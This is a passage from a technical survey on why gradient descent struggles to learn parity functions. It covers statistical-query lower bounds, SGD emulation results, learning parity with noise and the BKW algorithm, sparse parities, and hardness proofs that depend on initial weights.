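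The table is symmetric because multiplying the parity on S by the parity on all d bits gives the parity on the bits outside S. Each bit in S appears twice in the product and cancels. A query can include this multiplication. If k = d − 1, the product is the one missing bit. For each bit i, the learner queries the average of y·x_i times the full parity, and the answer is close to 1 for the missing bit and close to 0 for the others. For 100 bits, 100 queries with a tolerance of 0.4 are enough. If k = d, there is only one candidate, so the learner needs no queries.

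The number of candidate functions can't explain why ordinary networks fail on parities of d − 1 or d bits. They fail because a query that can identify these parities requires a function that already contains a parity on nearly all the bits, which a network with random starting weights is unlikely to provide.

### Hard classes

A class is at least as hard to learn as any class it contains, because the learner must succeed on every function in it. Parities are hard, so the many classes that contain them are hard too.

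The class of functions of k unknown bits includes the parities on those bits, so its SQ dimension is at least C(d, k). For fixed k, the class is not much harder to learn than this lower bound implies. A function of k bits with values ±1 has Fourier coefficients that are multiples of 2^(1−k), so a learner can tell whether each one is zero using a tolerance just under 2^(−k). Testing every set of up to k bits takes about d^k queries and reveals all the relevant bits. Many functions in this class, such as majority, are far easier to learn.

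A decision tree tests one bit at a time and reaches a label at a leaf. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs. The truth table for parity on log₂ d of the d input bits has d rows, so a tree with d leaves can compute it. A DNF formula can compute it with d/2 terms, one for each row with an odd number of ones. Blum and colleagues conclude that learning polynomial-size trees or DNF formulas takes at least d^(c·log d) queries for some constant c, even when each answer has an error as small as d^(−c·log d). With d = 1,024, a tree of 1,024 leaves can compute any of about 3 × 10^23 parities on ten bits. If each answer can be off by 0.01, the learner would need about 3 × 10^19 queries.

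This is still much less than exponential. Kearns notes that a known algorithm for constant-depth circuits, which include DNF formulas, works with statistical queries and takes time d^(polylog d), where the exponent is a power of log d. Blum and colleagues also show that a learner can weakly learn DNF formulas in polynomial time if it can ask for the label of any input it chooses. Such formulas always have some fairly large Fourier coefficients, and the learner can use these labels to find them.

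Finite automata are harder to learn. They read the input one bit at a time and keep track only of which of a fixed number of states they are in. For every subset of the d input bits, some automaton with 2d + 1 states computes the parity, so the SQ dimension of this class is exponential in d.

Periodic functions with different frequencies are almost uncorrelated, although the class contains no parities. Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, studied waves ψ(ax) of a single real number x, where ψ has period 1 and a is a hidden whole number below A. The variance of the gradient is at most about 1/√A, and the SQ dimension is at least about A^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Shamir needed many input dimensions, whereas one is enough here if the frequency is exponentially large. In an experiment with ψ(x)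 equal to the fractional part of x, a small ReLU network trained on high frequencies never got below a squared error of 1/12, which a constant guess of ½ also achieves.

Takhanov and colleagues used similar methods for multiplication by a hidden number a modulo a prime p, where the label of x is the last binary digit of the remainder of ax after division by p. The cross-predictability of this class, which is the average squared correlation between the functions for two hidden multipliers, is at most a constant times (log p)²/p. This is close to the lowest possible value for p − 1 functions. The gradient variance is at most about (log p)/√p, and the SQ dimension is at least about p^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a 256-bit prime, p^(1/3) is about 10^25. For p = 97 it is less than 5, which is too small to show that learning is hard. They note that networks do learn multiplication modulo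 small primes, sometimes after a long stretch without apparent progress.

In the vector case, the hidden vector s and the input x each have n entries, and the target is their inner product modulo q, which is a parity when q = 2. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, bounds the gradient variance by about q·q^(−n/2) when s and x are uniform, or roughly 10^−800 for sizes used in cryptography. If the input entries are restricted to 0 through a − 1, with a smaller than q, the bound weakens to about q·a^(−n/2). This fits with neural attacks on these problems, which first transform the data into inputs of this restricted kind, although a weaker upper bound does not prove that the gradient becomes useful.

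### Easy classes

Under uniform inputs, a learner can learn a conjunction, which is an AND of some of the d input bits, with d + 1 statistical queries. For each bit, it queries how often that bit is false while the label is true. The answer is zero if the bit belongs to the conjunction and half the frequency of true labels if it does not. One more query estimates that frequency, and if it is below the permitted error, always predicting "false" is good enough.

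Majorities of 15 out of 30 bits contrast more sharply with parity, because there are exactly as many of them as there are parities on 15 of the bits, about 155 million. Each relevant bit has a correlation of 0.21 with the majority and each irrelevant bit has none, so thirty queries with a tolerance of 0.1 identify all 15 relevant bits. Two randomly chosen majorities have a correlation of about one third, so the cross-predictability of the class is around 0.1, compared with less than one in a hundred million for the parities. Size therefore makes a class hard only when its members are also nearly uncorrelated.

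Easy classes can become hard when no function in the class fits the labels exactly. Reyzin notes that SQ algorithms cannot efficiently learn conjunctions in the agnostic setting, where the labels may be arbitrary and the learner must do nearly as well as the best conjunction.

| Class, with uniform inputs | Reason | Size of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| All parities on d bits | All are uncorrelated | SQ dimension 2^d |
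| Parities on k bits | All are uncorrelated | SQ dimension C(d, k) |
| Functions of k unknown bits | Contain k-bit parities | SQ dimension at least C(d, k) |
| Polynomial-size decision trees and DNF formulas | Contain parities on log₂ d bits | At least d^(c·log d) queries |
| Finite automata with 2d + 1 states | Contain all parities | SQ dimension exponential in d |
| Waves with a hidden frequency below A | Frequencies nearly uncorrelated | SQ dimension at least about A^(1/3) |
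| Last bit of ax modulo p, with a hidden | Multipliers nearly uncorrelated | SQ dimension at least about p^(1/3) |
| Conjunctions | Each bit can be tested alone | d + 1 queries suffice |
| Majorities of k bits | Each relevant bit has a correlation of about 0.8/√k | d queries suffice, with tolerance just under 0.4/√k |

### What the lower bounds assume

SQ lower bounds allow worst-case error in each answer. In the counting proof, the adversary always uses this error to hide the signal, which random sampling would not do. Reyzin describes a version by Yang in which each answer is the average of q over fresh random examples. Learning then still requires a total number of examples at least proportional to the SQ dimension, so parities remain hard. But a gradient computed from a small batch gives thousands of numbers about the same few examples. Yang's version does not allow this, so the bounds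 do not automatically cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

Like the gradient bound, SQ bounds concern whole classes and show only that each algorithm fails on some member. For parities, the counting proof also shows that an algorithm that asks few queries fails on almost all of them. For other classes, the hard members may be rare. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* combines the 2^d parities with about 2^(d²) functions that agree with the first input bit on all but d inputs. The SQ dimension of this class is at least 2^d, yet the first bit predicts almost every function in it nearly perfectly. The cross-predictability is close to 1, which correctly reflects that a typical member is easy.

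Conversely, high cross-predictability doesn't guarantee that functions are easy to learn. *Provable limitations of deep learning* describes a distribution that yields one of the two constant functions with total probability 2/ln d, and a random function otherwise. Its cross-predictability is about 4/(ln d)², which is far from tiny, but only the constant functions are efficiently learnable. Likewise, a single fixed function has a cross-predictability of 1 however hard it is to find.

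None of these lower bounds depends on an unproved conjecture. Kearns stresses that the parity result needs "no unproven complexity assumptions", and *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016) describes SQ lower bounds as information-theoretic. They count queries, not computing time, so a learner with unlimited computing power between queries would need just as many. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation, with a machine-checked proof, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that many hardness results had assumed the conjecture and can no longer rely on it. The refutation does not affect the SQ lower bounds because they never assumed the conjecture.

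These bounds are certain, but they cover only learners that use only averages over the data. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* shows that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn the class of parities on roughly the first log d · log log d bits, but that another algorithm learns it efficiently even when some labels are wrong.

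## What gradient descent loses compared with other algorithms

Gaussian elimination learns parity because it works with individual labelled examples, whereas a statistical query returns only an average. Gradient descent on full gradients is also restricted to averages. Stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of one avoids this restriction because each step uses a single example, which the gradient can contain in full. How much gradient descent loses therefore depends on the batch size, the arithmetic precision, the network and its initial weights, and the fraction of wrong labels.

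### Storing an example in the weights

One step of gradient descent can store a complete labelled Boolean example in the d + 1 parameters of the linear network N(x) = w·x + b. The weights and bias start at zero, and the loss is ½(N(x) − y)². On one example, the slope of the loss is −y·x_i for weight w_i and −y for the bias b, so one step with step size 1 sets w_i = y·x_i and b = y. If the input is (−1, +1, +1, −1) and the label is −1, the weights become (+1, −1, −1, +1) and the bias becomes −1. The bias is the label, and multiplying the weights by the bias gives back the input.

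Larger networks lose information about examples in the same way. On one example, the gradient for the input weights of any first-layer unit is a number times x. With a batch of 64, the step keeps only the average of y·x_i for each bit, and a huge number of batches have the same averages.

A network that stores examples still needs a way to learn from them. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* builds the learning algorithm into the network's initial weights. A Boolean circuit of polynomial size can carry out any polynomial-time computation, and a neural network can imitate the circuit. One part of the network can therefore run Gaussian elimination while other weights serve as its memory, and SGD only has to supply the data.

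The theorem covers any distribution over target functions that some algorithm learns in polynomial time from polynomially many examples. If that algorithm reaches accuracy α, then a polynomial-size network trained by single-example SGD also reaches α, minus an error that vanishes as d grows. The initial weights take polynomial time to compute and do not depend on the target. The result still holds with a small amount of random noise in the gradients, at a level that prevents full-gradient descent from learning parities.

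So any proof that gradient descent cannot learn parity must restrict the network, the initial weights or the training procedure. The same paper proves that low cross-predictability again prevents SGD from learning if each step updates only a few weights, or if training adds enough noise to the initial weights and the gradients. The limit on updates makes sense because copying a d-bit example in the simple network above changes d + 1 weights at once.

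The construction has little practical use, because someone who can write elimination into the initial weights could run elimination instead. But it shows that SGD itself is not the obstacle to learning parity.

### Batch size and numerical precision

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, investigated whether emulation still works with larger batches. In their model, the computation limits each example's gradient entries to the range from −1 to +1, averages them over a batch of b examples, and rounds each average to a multiple of ρ, with an error of at most ¾ρ. The number ρ is the gradient precision, and a smaller ρ means finer arithmetic. They proved that:

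- if bρ is less than 1/8, SGD can emulate any learning algorithm that works from examples;
- if b grows faster than log(d)/ρ², SGD with polynomially many weights and steps can learn only what statistical queries can learn;
- whatever the batch size, SGD can emulate any statistical query algorithm.

The emulation with larger batches has to recover individual examples from averages. For uniform inputs, one way to do this is with a filter r(x) that is 1 if the first seven bits of x match a chosen pattern and 0 otherwise. A random input matches with probability 1/128, so about 36 percent of batches of 100 contain exactly one match. Abbe and colleagues construct networks in which the gradients of chosen weights are the answers to chosen queries, such as the average of r(x) over the batch. If that average is 1/100, the batch contains exactly one match. The averages of r(x)·x_i and r(x)·y are then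 the bits and label of the matching example divided by 100, so multiplying by 100 recovers the example.

Changing the pattern from batch to batch gives a fair sample of inputs. Recovering forty examples, enough to identify a parity on 30 bits, takes about 110 batches, or 11,000 examples. That is far more than elimination needs, but far fewer than the billion needed to detect the average signal. Abbe and colleagues use a more general procedure they call sample extraction, which combines queries on several independent batches and doesn't require uniform inputs.

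The filter works only if the arithmetic is precise enough to represent a change of 1/b in an average, so one threshold depends on bρ. The other threshold comes from sampling noise, which makes an average over b examples fluctuate by about 1/√b. When this fluctuation is much smaller than ρ, it is lost in rounding, and the algorithm receives the average over all inputs with an error of about ρ, which is the answer to a statistical query. The log(d) factor ensures that this holds for all the weights and steps at once.

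Suppose the precision ρ is 2^−10, or 1/1,024. At batch size b = 100, bρ is about 0.098, which is below 1/8, so SGD can emulate any algorithm. At b = 256, bρ is 0.25 and neither result applies, but the case may well turn out like b = 100, because one example still shifts the average by 4ρ. The case b = 100,000 is harder to guess, because one example shifts the average by only about ρ/100, while the sampling noise is still about 3ρ. The result for large batches compares b with log(d)/ρ², which is about 7 million for d = 1,000. It concerns growth rates, so it gives no exact cutoff, but at b = 100 million the sampling noise is only about a tenth of ρ.

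| Binary digits kept | Precision ρ | Emulation possible for b below | log(d)/ρ² at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/256 | 32 | about 450,000 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 128 | about 7 million |
| 11 | 1/2,048 | 256 | about 29 million |
| 24 | 1/17 million | about 2 million | about 2 × 10^15 |

The rows for 8 and 11 digits correspond to the common 16-bit formats, and the last row to 32-bit numbers. The table uses a fixed grid between −1 and +1, so it understates the precision of floating-point numbers near zero.

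Abbe and colleagues also proved that random batches are not essential. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses the same m training examples at every step, can emulate any algorithm that learns from m examples if ρ is below 1/(8m). With 24 binary digits of precision, this covers training sets of up to about 2 million examples. Earlier lower bounds for full gradients do not contradict this, because they assume that noise is added to each gradient or that the gradient is averaged over all possible inputs.

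Ordinary training, with batches of 64 and 32-bit arithmetic, is well within the range where emulation is possible. Batch size and precision alone therefore cannot explain why ordinary networks fail on parity. The theorem guarantees only that some network with suitable initial weights succeeds, and that network is very different from an ordinary one with random weights.

### Lower bounds for plain SGD

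Statistical query bounds apply to ordinary networks, but they do not describe the noise in ordinary SGD. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves lower bounds for plain SGD with one example per step and no added noise.

Barzilai and Shamir argue that the SQ model can be too pessimistic because it allows the worst possible error in every answer. Suppose training computes 10,000 gradients at nearly the same weights, each from a fresh batch of 64. The sampling error in one gradient is about G/8, where G is the typical size of one example's gradient. Errors from different batches are independent and mostly cancel, so the average of all 10,000 gradients is off by only about G/800. In the SQ model, an adversary can push every error in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. Barzilai and Shamir list several problems on which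 standard procedures perform better than SQ bounds predict, including estimating a matrix from noisy observations, finding a hidden direction in a noisy multi-dimensional array (tensor PCA), and some sparse prediction problems. Parity is another example, although the networks that learn it with SGD are highly artificial.

The targets are "multi-index" functions, meaning they depend on the input x only through a few hidden directions, or "single-index" functions if there is one direction u. The network can have any architecture as long as its first layer is linear, so its output depends on x only through the inner products of x with the layer's m weight vectors. The alignment between network and target is the cosine of the smallest angle between the space spanned by the weight vectors and the space spanned by the hidden directions. It is 0 if the two spaces are at right angles and 1 if they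 share a direction.

For a single weight vector w, each SGD step adds a number times the current input:

w after T steps = initial w − η·(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T·x_T),

where η is the step size and a_t is the slope of the loss with respect to w·x on example t. Suppose first that all the a_t equal a constant a and the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors. The weights then follow a random walk with no preferred direction. The sum has length about a·√(Td), but its component along u is only about a·√T. The alignment is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000, and more steps do not improve it.

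In real training, a_t depends on x_t and on all earlier steps, so the walk could drift towards u. But the average drift is the population gradient, which is close to zero while the alignment is small. The main technical result is that the alignment then stays small for a long time, and the loss stays close to that of a trivial predictor.

The proof assumes that the inputs average zero, have no heavy tails in any direction, and have a squared length close to a fixed multiple of d. It also assumes that the gradient condition number does not grow strongly with d. For one weight vector, this number is essentially the largest possible a_t² divided by the average a_t². A moderate value rules out runs in which a few rare examples cause most of the movement. Barzilai and Shamir expect this condition to hold widely, since practitioners already use methods such as batch normalization to keep gradients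 well-behaved.

They derive two kinds of bound. For periodic targets like Shamir's cosine functions, standard SGD on a two-layer network needs more than polynomially many examples. Earlier results of this kind relied on SQ arguments. For other single-index and multi-index targets, a broad set of predictors needs about

d^(k* − 1) examples, and at least about d,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The information exponent k* is the degree of the lowest non-constant term in the target's expansion into Hermite polynomials, which play the role for Gaussian inputs that parities play for bits. For the target z³ − 3z, where z = u·x, the exponent is 3, so 1,000 input dimensions take on the order of a million examples. A product of the signs of p inputs, the Gaussian counterpart of a sparse parity, has exponent p and so requires about d^(p−1) examples. Ordinary networks trained on sparse Boolean parities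 show a similar cost.

Dense Boolean parity is not among these applications. Barzilai and Shamir treat periodic functions as its extension to continuous inputs, but the two differ in an important way. If the inputs are Gaussian and w is perpendicular to u, then w·x is independent of u·x and gives no information about the target. This fails for bits. The parity of two ±1 bits is a function of x₁ + x₂, because it is +1 when the sum is 2 or −2 and −1 when the sum is 0, so the hidden direction is (1, 1). But x₁ − x₂ also determines the parity, even though its direction, (1, −1), is perpendicular to (1, 1).

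Counting each relevant bit as a separate hidden direction avoids this problem, but for a parity on half the input bits, even a random weight vector then has an alignment of about 0.7, so SGD has no small alignment to preserve.

The argument also requires a first layer narrower than the input. A first layer with d or more units and random weights spans the whole input space, so its alignment is 1 before training starts. The argument therefore does not cover the 2017 parity network, which had 300 units for 30 bits. Nor do the bounds conflict with the emulation results, because an emulating network can pass every input bit through its first layer.

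The new bounds strengthen the case that SGD fails on parity-like functions, because they no longer depend on artificial noise. A proof for ordinary wide networks on dense Boolean parity would need a measure of progress other than alignment.

### Parity with wrong labels

So far, elimination has had a great advantage because every label was correct. In learning parity with noise (LPN), each label is independently wrong with probability η, and the learner still has to find the hidden set S.

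Elimination works by adding equations, and adding them accumulates the errors. Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, give the standard formula. To derive it, write each error as −1 and each correct label as +1. The average of one such sign is 1 − 2η, so the average of the product of j independent signs is (1 − 2η)^j. The sum of j labels is therefore wrong with probability

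(1 − (1 − 2η)^j) / 2.

With 30 bits and one label in ten wrong, each bit of the solution is typically a sum of about 15 labels. Each bit is therefore wrong with probability (1 − 0.8^15)/2 ≈ 0.48, barely better than a coin flip.

The learner can instead pick 30 equations at random, solve them, test the answer on further examples, and start again if it fails. About one set of 30 in 24 contains no wrong label, so the whole search takes well under a second. The expected number of attempts grows like 1/(1 − η)^d, or roughly e^(ηd). At η = 0.1, that is about 38,000 attempts for 100 bits and about 53 trillion for 300 bits. If η is about (ln d)/d, the learner needs only about d attempts on average, and the problem is easy again.

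Wrong labels do much less harm to gradient descent than to elimination. They only shrink every correlation by the factor 1 − 2η, so at η = 0.1 detecting the signal takes about 1.6 times as many examples. Gradient descent's 2^d scaling was already infeasible and gets only slightly worse, while elimination loses its polynomial running time.

The fastest known algorithm for high noise is due to Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, and researchers call it BKW. It limits the damage by using sums of only a few equations. Suppose there are 1,024 bits, written as 0 and 1, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. The algorithm works as follows:

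1. Split the bit positions into five blocks of about 205.
2. Group the examples by the contents of the first block, and in each group add one example to all the others. The first block of the resulting examples is now all zeros.
3. Repeat this for the next three blocks. Each remaining example is then a sum of 16 original ones, with ones only in the last block.
4. Find an example with a single 1, at position i. Its label states whether bit i belongs to S, apart from the noise.

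The label is right only slightly more than half the time, because (1 − 2η)^16 is 2^−16. A reliable answer requires a majority vote over about 2^32 such labels. Each block has 2^205 possible contents, so each run needs a few times that many examples, and the total comes to roughly 2^240. Random retries would take about 2^425 attempts, and testing all sets would take 2^1,024.

Bangachev (2026) points out in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* that BKW works where no sum of up to about 1/η inputs cancels completely. BKW makes up for the noise in longer sums by using nearly exponentially many of them.

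In general, BKW needs 2^(O(d/log d)) time and examples. A variant by Lyubashevsky uses only d^(1+γ) examples, for any small constant γ, but takes 2^(O(d/log log d)) time. Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, summarizes the best running times as about e^(ηd) when η is well below 1/log d, and 2^(O(d/log d)) when η is higher. On the order of d/(1 − 2η)² examples are enough to identify S, so these long running times are not due to a lack of information.

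With clean labels, gradient descent takes exponential time where other algorithms take polynomial time. With a constant fraction of wrong labels, the best known algorithms also take more than polynomial time, and the exponent for gradient descent is larger by a factor of about log d. That still makes an enormous difference in running time, as the figures for 1,024 bits show. Using SGD to emulate BKW does not help much, because it is no faster than BKW itself. If LPN is hard for all polynomial-time algorithms, then it is hard for SGD on every polynomial-size network, no matter how someone chooses the initial weights.

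### Sparse parities with noise

If only k of the d bits matter, a learner can test all C(d, k) candidates even with noisy labels. Dachman-Soled, Gong and colleagues describe earlier, faster algorithms that run in time d^(ck), where c is a constant below 1. They also developed an algorithm for constant noise rates that uses a subroutine from BKW.

Gregory Valiant's algorithm is the classic improvement over testing all candidates. If S is split into two halves A and B, then y times the parity on A equals the parity on B on every correctly labelled example. Finding S therefore amounts to finding one correlated pair among the roughly d^(k/2) sets of k/2 bits. Comparing every pair would take about d^k operations, but fast matrix multiplication can handle many pairs at once. This reduces the running time to about d^(ωk/3), where multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω operations.

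Until this year, the best known value of ω was about 2.37, which gave a running time of d^(0.79k). *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI released a method with exponent 9/4, formalized in the proof checker Lean. This reduces the running time to d^(0.75k). For 10,000 bits with six relevant ones, that is about 10^18 operations, down from about 10^19, ignoring constant factors. Exhaustive search would check about 10^21 sets.

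Gradient descent is much closer to the best algorithms here. The work it needs to learn sparse parities grows roughly like d^(k−1), which is 10^20 in this example.

Elimination becomes useful again when few labels are wrong. The learner picks k/η bit positions at random and solves for those alone, using as many examples as there are chosen positions. An attempt succeeds if the chosen positions include all k relevant ones and the labels used are all correct. This takes about (e·ηd/k)^k attempts on average, provided that k/η is less than d. With 10,000 bits, six relevant ones and one wrong label in a thousand, that is about 9,000 attempts. Each attempt solves 6,000 equations, which takes roughly 2 × 10^11 operations, so the total is about 2 × 10^15 operations, far fewer than Valiant's algorithm needs.

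The similarly named "sparse LPN", or noisy k-XOR, is a different problem in which the hidden set can be large but each input contains only k ones. Two examples with identical inputs turn up after about d^(k/2) examples, and adding them cancels the hidden part of their labels. Mao developed an algorithm that uses fewer examples as the allowed running time increases, and showed that tests based on low-degree polynomials cannot do substantially better. Bangachev widened the range of low noise rates that algorithms can handle in time d^(O(k)), again with elimination as the last step. Neither result speeds up LPN with uniform inputs.

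### How strong the evidence for LPN's hardness is

No one has proved that LPN is hard, but cryptographers rely on its hardness for authentication protocols and encryption. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call it a foundational assumption in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*. According to Mao, the conjectured hardness extends even to noise rates of about (log d)²/d, only slightly above the range in which random retries succeed.

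Only rare instances of LPN might be hard. Aggarwal, Gupta and Li address this concern by combining independent problems into one. For example, joining the inputs of two 100-bit LPN problems with η = 0.1 end to end and adding their labels gives a 200-bit LPN problem with noise rate 0.18, and solving it solves both. They use this construction to turn an algorithm that succeeds on a small fraction of large instances into one that succeeds on almost all smaller instances with a lower noise rate.

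Another kind of evidence would be a proof that random instances of LPN are as hard to solve as the worst instances of some well-studied problem. Such proofs exist for learning with errors, a related problem with numbers modulo a larger q, where the hard problem concerns lattices. For LPN, earlier proofs only covered noise rates too close to ½ for public-key encryption. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* reaches noise rates of d^(−α) for any constant α between 0 and 1. Its proof relies on an assumption about linear codes. A linear code is the set of label lists that all possible hidden sets produce on a fixed list of inputs. The paper assumes that no efficient algorithm can recover the hidden set from noisy labels for every linear code, and that none can distinguish noisy label lists of a companion code, the dual, from random bits for every linear code. This combined assumption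 is new, and cryptographers have not studied it independently.

Algorithms published in 2026 have not beaten BKW's running time. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (September 2026) gives an algorithm that certifies that a random system of equations has no good solution, which is harder than finding a hidden one. Its running time matches those of BKW and Lyubashevsky's variant.

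The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does not seem to threaten LPN directly. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves 3-SAT on n variables in time about 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)). A direct translation of LPN into 3-SAT breaks each equation into clauses of three variables, which adds about d/2 new variables per equation. With at least d equations, the formula has at least about d²/2 variables, and the 3-SAT algorithm would take longer than testing all 2^d sets. But the evidence for the hypothesis also included many years of failed attempts to find a faster algorithm, and the evidence that LPN is hard is still largely of that kind.

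## How initial weights make a single fixed function hard

In all the lower bounds so far, the learner has to pick out the target from many candidates. These bounds do not explain why networks fail on the full parity, which needs no statistical queries when it is the only candidate. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, noted that fully connected networks with Gaussian initial weights fail on this parity in experiments, and left the proof as an open problem.

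Any explanation of why a single fixed function is hard to learn has to mention the network and its starting weights. A network of d + 1 hidden units can compute the full parity exactly, and if training starts with weights that do this, the loss is zero before the first step. Gradient descent can also learn the full parity from starting weights that contain much less information about it, such as first-layer weights all equal to 1. A theorem that one fixed function is hard therefore has to specify starting weights that someone could choose without knowing the target, and show that training from them fails.

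### One target becomes many

If a fully connected network's first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution, shuffling the bit positions in the data doesn't change the probability that training succeeds. So a network that learns the parity on bits 1 to 15 of 30 would learn the parity on any other 15 bits equally well. This makes the single target as hard as the whole class of 155 million parities on 15 of the 30 bits. Mathematicians call the set of targets that these shuffles produce the function's orbit.

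Abbe and Boix-Adserà turned this into a general bound. They define the alignment A of a target as the largest average squared correlation that any one function, scaled to mean square 1, can have with the members of the orbit. If the distribution of starting weights is also symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of an input bit makes no difference either, and the orbit includes those flips. In that case,

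A = the maximum over k of (sum of squared Fourier coefficients on sets of k bits) / C(d, k).

For a parity on 50 of 100 bits, A is about 10^−29. Suppose noisy gradient descent takes T steps of size η, caps the network's gradient at length R and adds noise of standard deviation τ to each weight at every step. The probability that it beats the loss of a network that always outputs 0 by more than ε is then at most

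ηR·√(T·A)/(2τ) + A/ε.

With a million steps, ηR/τ equal to a million and ε = 0.001, this is less than two in a million.

The bound leads to an exact condition for weak learning. Some fully connected network with symmetric starting weights can weakly learn a function if and only if the function has a Fourier coefficient of at least inverse-polynomial size on a set containing either at most a constant number of bits or all but a constant number of the d bits. If such a network of any depth can weakly learn the function, a two-layer one can too.

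Sign flips alone can also make a fixed function hard. Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider the sum of all d input bits, each +1 or −1, modulo 8. Shuffling the bits leaves this function unchanged, but flipping the signs of different bits produces an exponentially large family of functions. They prove that, if learning parity with noise is hard, plain SGD on fully connected networks with symmetric initial weights cannot learn the function accurately from noisy labels in polynomial time. Their proof does not rely on adding noise to the gradients.

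This argument does not show that the full parity is hard. Shuffling the bits leaves the full parity unchanged, and flipping the sign of a bit multiplies it by −1, so its orbit has only two members, A equals 1, and the bound is vacuous. These symmetries alone cannot prove hardness, because starting weights of +1 and −1 have the same symmetries, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved that networks with such weights can weakly learn the full parity. A hardness proof has to use a property that distinguishes Gaussian weights from ±1 weights.

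### Correlation before training

A fixed function may be hard to learn because the untrained network barely correlates with it. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) defines the initial alignment as the largest value, over all neurons, of the neuron's squared correlation with the target, averaged over the random starting weights. The paper proves that if the initial alignment of a ReLU neuron with Gaussian weights is smaller than every fixed power of 1/d, noisy gradient descent cannot weakly learn an extended version of the target in polynomial time.

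The extended version has the same labels but adds irrelevant input bits, bringing the total to d^(1+c), where c can be any positive constant. For example, with c = ½, the full parity on 30 bits becomes a parity on 30 of about 164 bits. The proof needs the extra bits because it still uses orbits. More than 10^32 parities involve exactly 30 of 164 bits, whereas the original function's orbit contains only itself. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that low initial alignment also prevents suitable networks from learning the full parity itself, but could not prove it with this method.

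The initial alignment, unlike the size of an orbit, can be estimated from labelled examples without knowing the target. In an experiment with 100 input bits, the alignment for the parity of three bits was about 1/20 of the alignment for the majority, and a two-layer network generalized poorly on the parity after 100 passes over the data. This is weak support for the theorem, because the theorem concerns alignments that shrink faster than any polynomial. The alignment for a parity of a fixed number k of bits is at least of order d^−(k+1), so the theorem does not rule out learning it.

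### What a Gaussian hidden unit can detect

Shoshani and Shamir proved hardness for fixed parities without using orbits or padding. They train a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on the linear loss, also called the correlation loss, which is minus the average of the network's output times the label. This loss is −1 for a perfect network of the kind described in the first section and 0 for a network that always outputs 0.

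Consider one hidden unit with input weights w, bias b and output weight u. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so the gradient for input weight i is

−u · average of (parity on S) · x_i · (1 if w·x + b > 0, otherwise 0).

Multiplying the parity on S by x_i removes bit i from S if S contains it and adds it otherwise. The gradient is therefore −u times the Fourier coefficient of the unit's on/off function on the set that differs from S only in bit i. The unit is on when a weighted vote of the input bits exceeds a threshold, so its on/off function is a weighted majority.

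If all the weights are equal and the bias is zero, the weighted majority is the ordinary majority. Its Fourier coefficients are fairly large, and the one on all d bits shrinks only like 1/√d. Gaussian weights are unequal. With three of them, one is larger in magnitude than the other two combined about 65 percent of the time, so the unit depends on a single bit and has no correlation with the parity of all three. In the other 35 percent of cases, the unit computes a majority, up to sign flips of the inputs, and its coefficient on that parity is +¼ or −¼.

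Shoshani and Shamir show that the typical coefficient becomes exponentially small as S grows. If w is Gaussian and b = 0, then

average over w of (Fourier coefficient on S)² < 6·exp(−|S|/4).

Their proof begins by writing the squared coefficient as an average over two independent inputs x and y, and then averages over w first. The probability that a random direction w makes both w·x and w·y positive depends only on the angle between x and y. Let z_i = x_i·y_i, which is again a uniformly random bit. The average squared coefficient becomes

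(1/2π) · average over z of χ_S(z) · arcsin((z₁ + … + z_d)/d).

The arcsine has a power series in the mean of the z_i, and the j-th power of that mean expands into products of at most j different bits. If j < |S|, each product misses at least one bit of S, so it averages to zero against χ_S. Only terms with j ≥ |S| remain, and these are tiny because the mean is usually around 1/√d in size. The mean exceeds 1/√2 in size with probability at most 2·exp(−d/4), and otherwise its remaining powers are at most 2^(−|S|/2). Both bounds are of order exp(−|S|/4) or smaller.

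The table compares the coefficient on all d bits for equal weights with the bound for Gaussian weights. It lists only odd d, because without a bias the coefficient for Gaussian weights is exactly zero when d is even.

| Bits d | Equal weights | Gaussian weights, typical size at most |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.072 | 0.051 |
| 51 | 0.056 | 0.0042 |
| 101 | 0.040 | 0.0000081 |
| 1,001 | 0.013 | about 10^−54 |

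At 31 bits the bound hardly separates the two cases, but the true gap is much larger. Evaluating the arcsine formula exactly for d = 3, 5, 7 and 9 gives average squared coefficients of 0.022, 0.0036, 0.00071 and 0.00015. These fall by a factor of about 5 for every two extra bits, while the bound falls by a factor of 1.6. If the factor stays at 4 or more, the typical coefficient at 31 bits is at most about 0.000006. A Gaussian unit then detects the full parity about as weakly as a randomly chosen one.

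### Why small gradients produce a random walk

A small gradient at typical starting weights doesn't prove that the function is hard to learn. The gradient is large at some weights, such as those where a unit weighs all the bits in S equally, and training might reach them. Shoshani and Shamir rule this out for perturbed gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise to every weight at every step, with the same standard deviation σ as the starting weights.

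Their argument compares the real run with an altered one:

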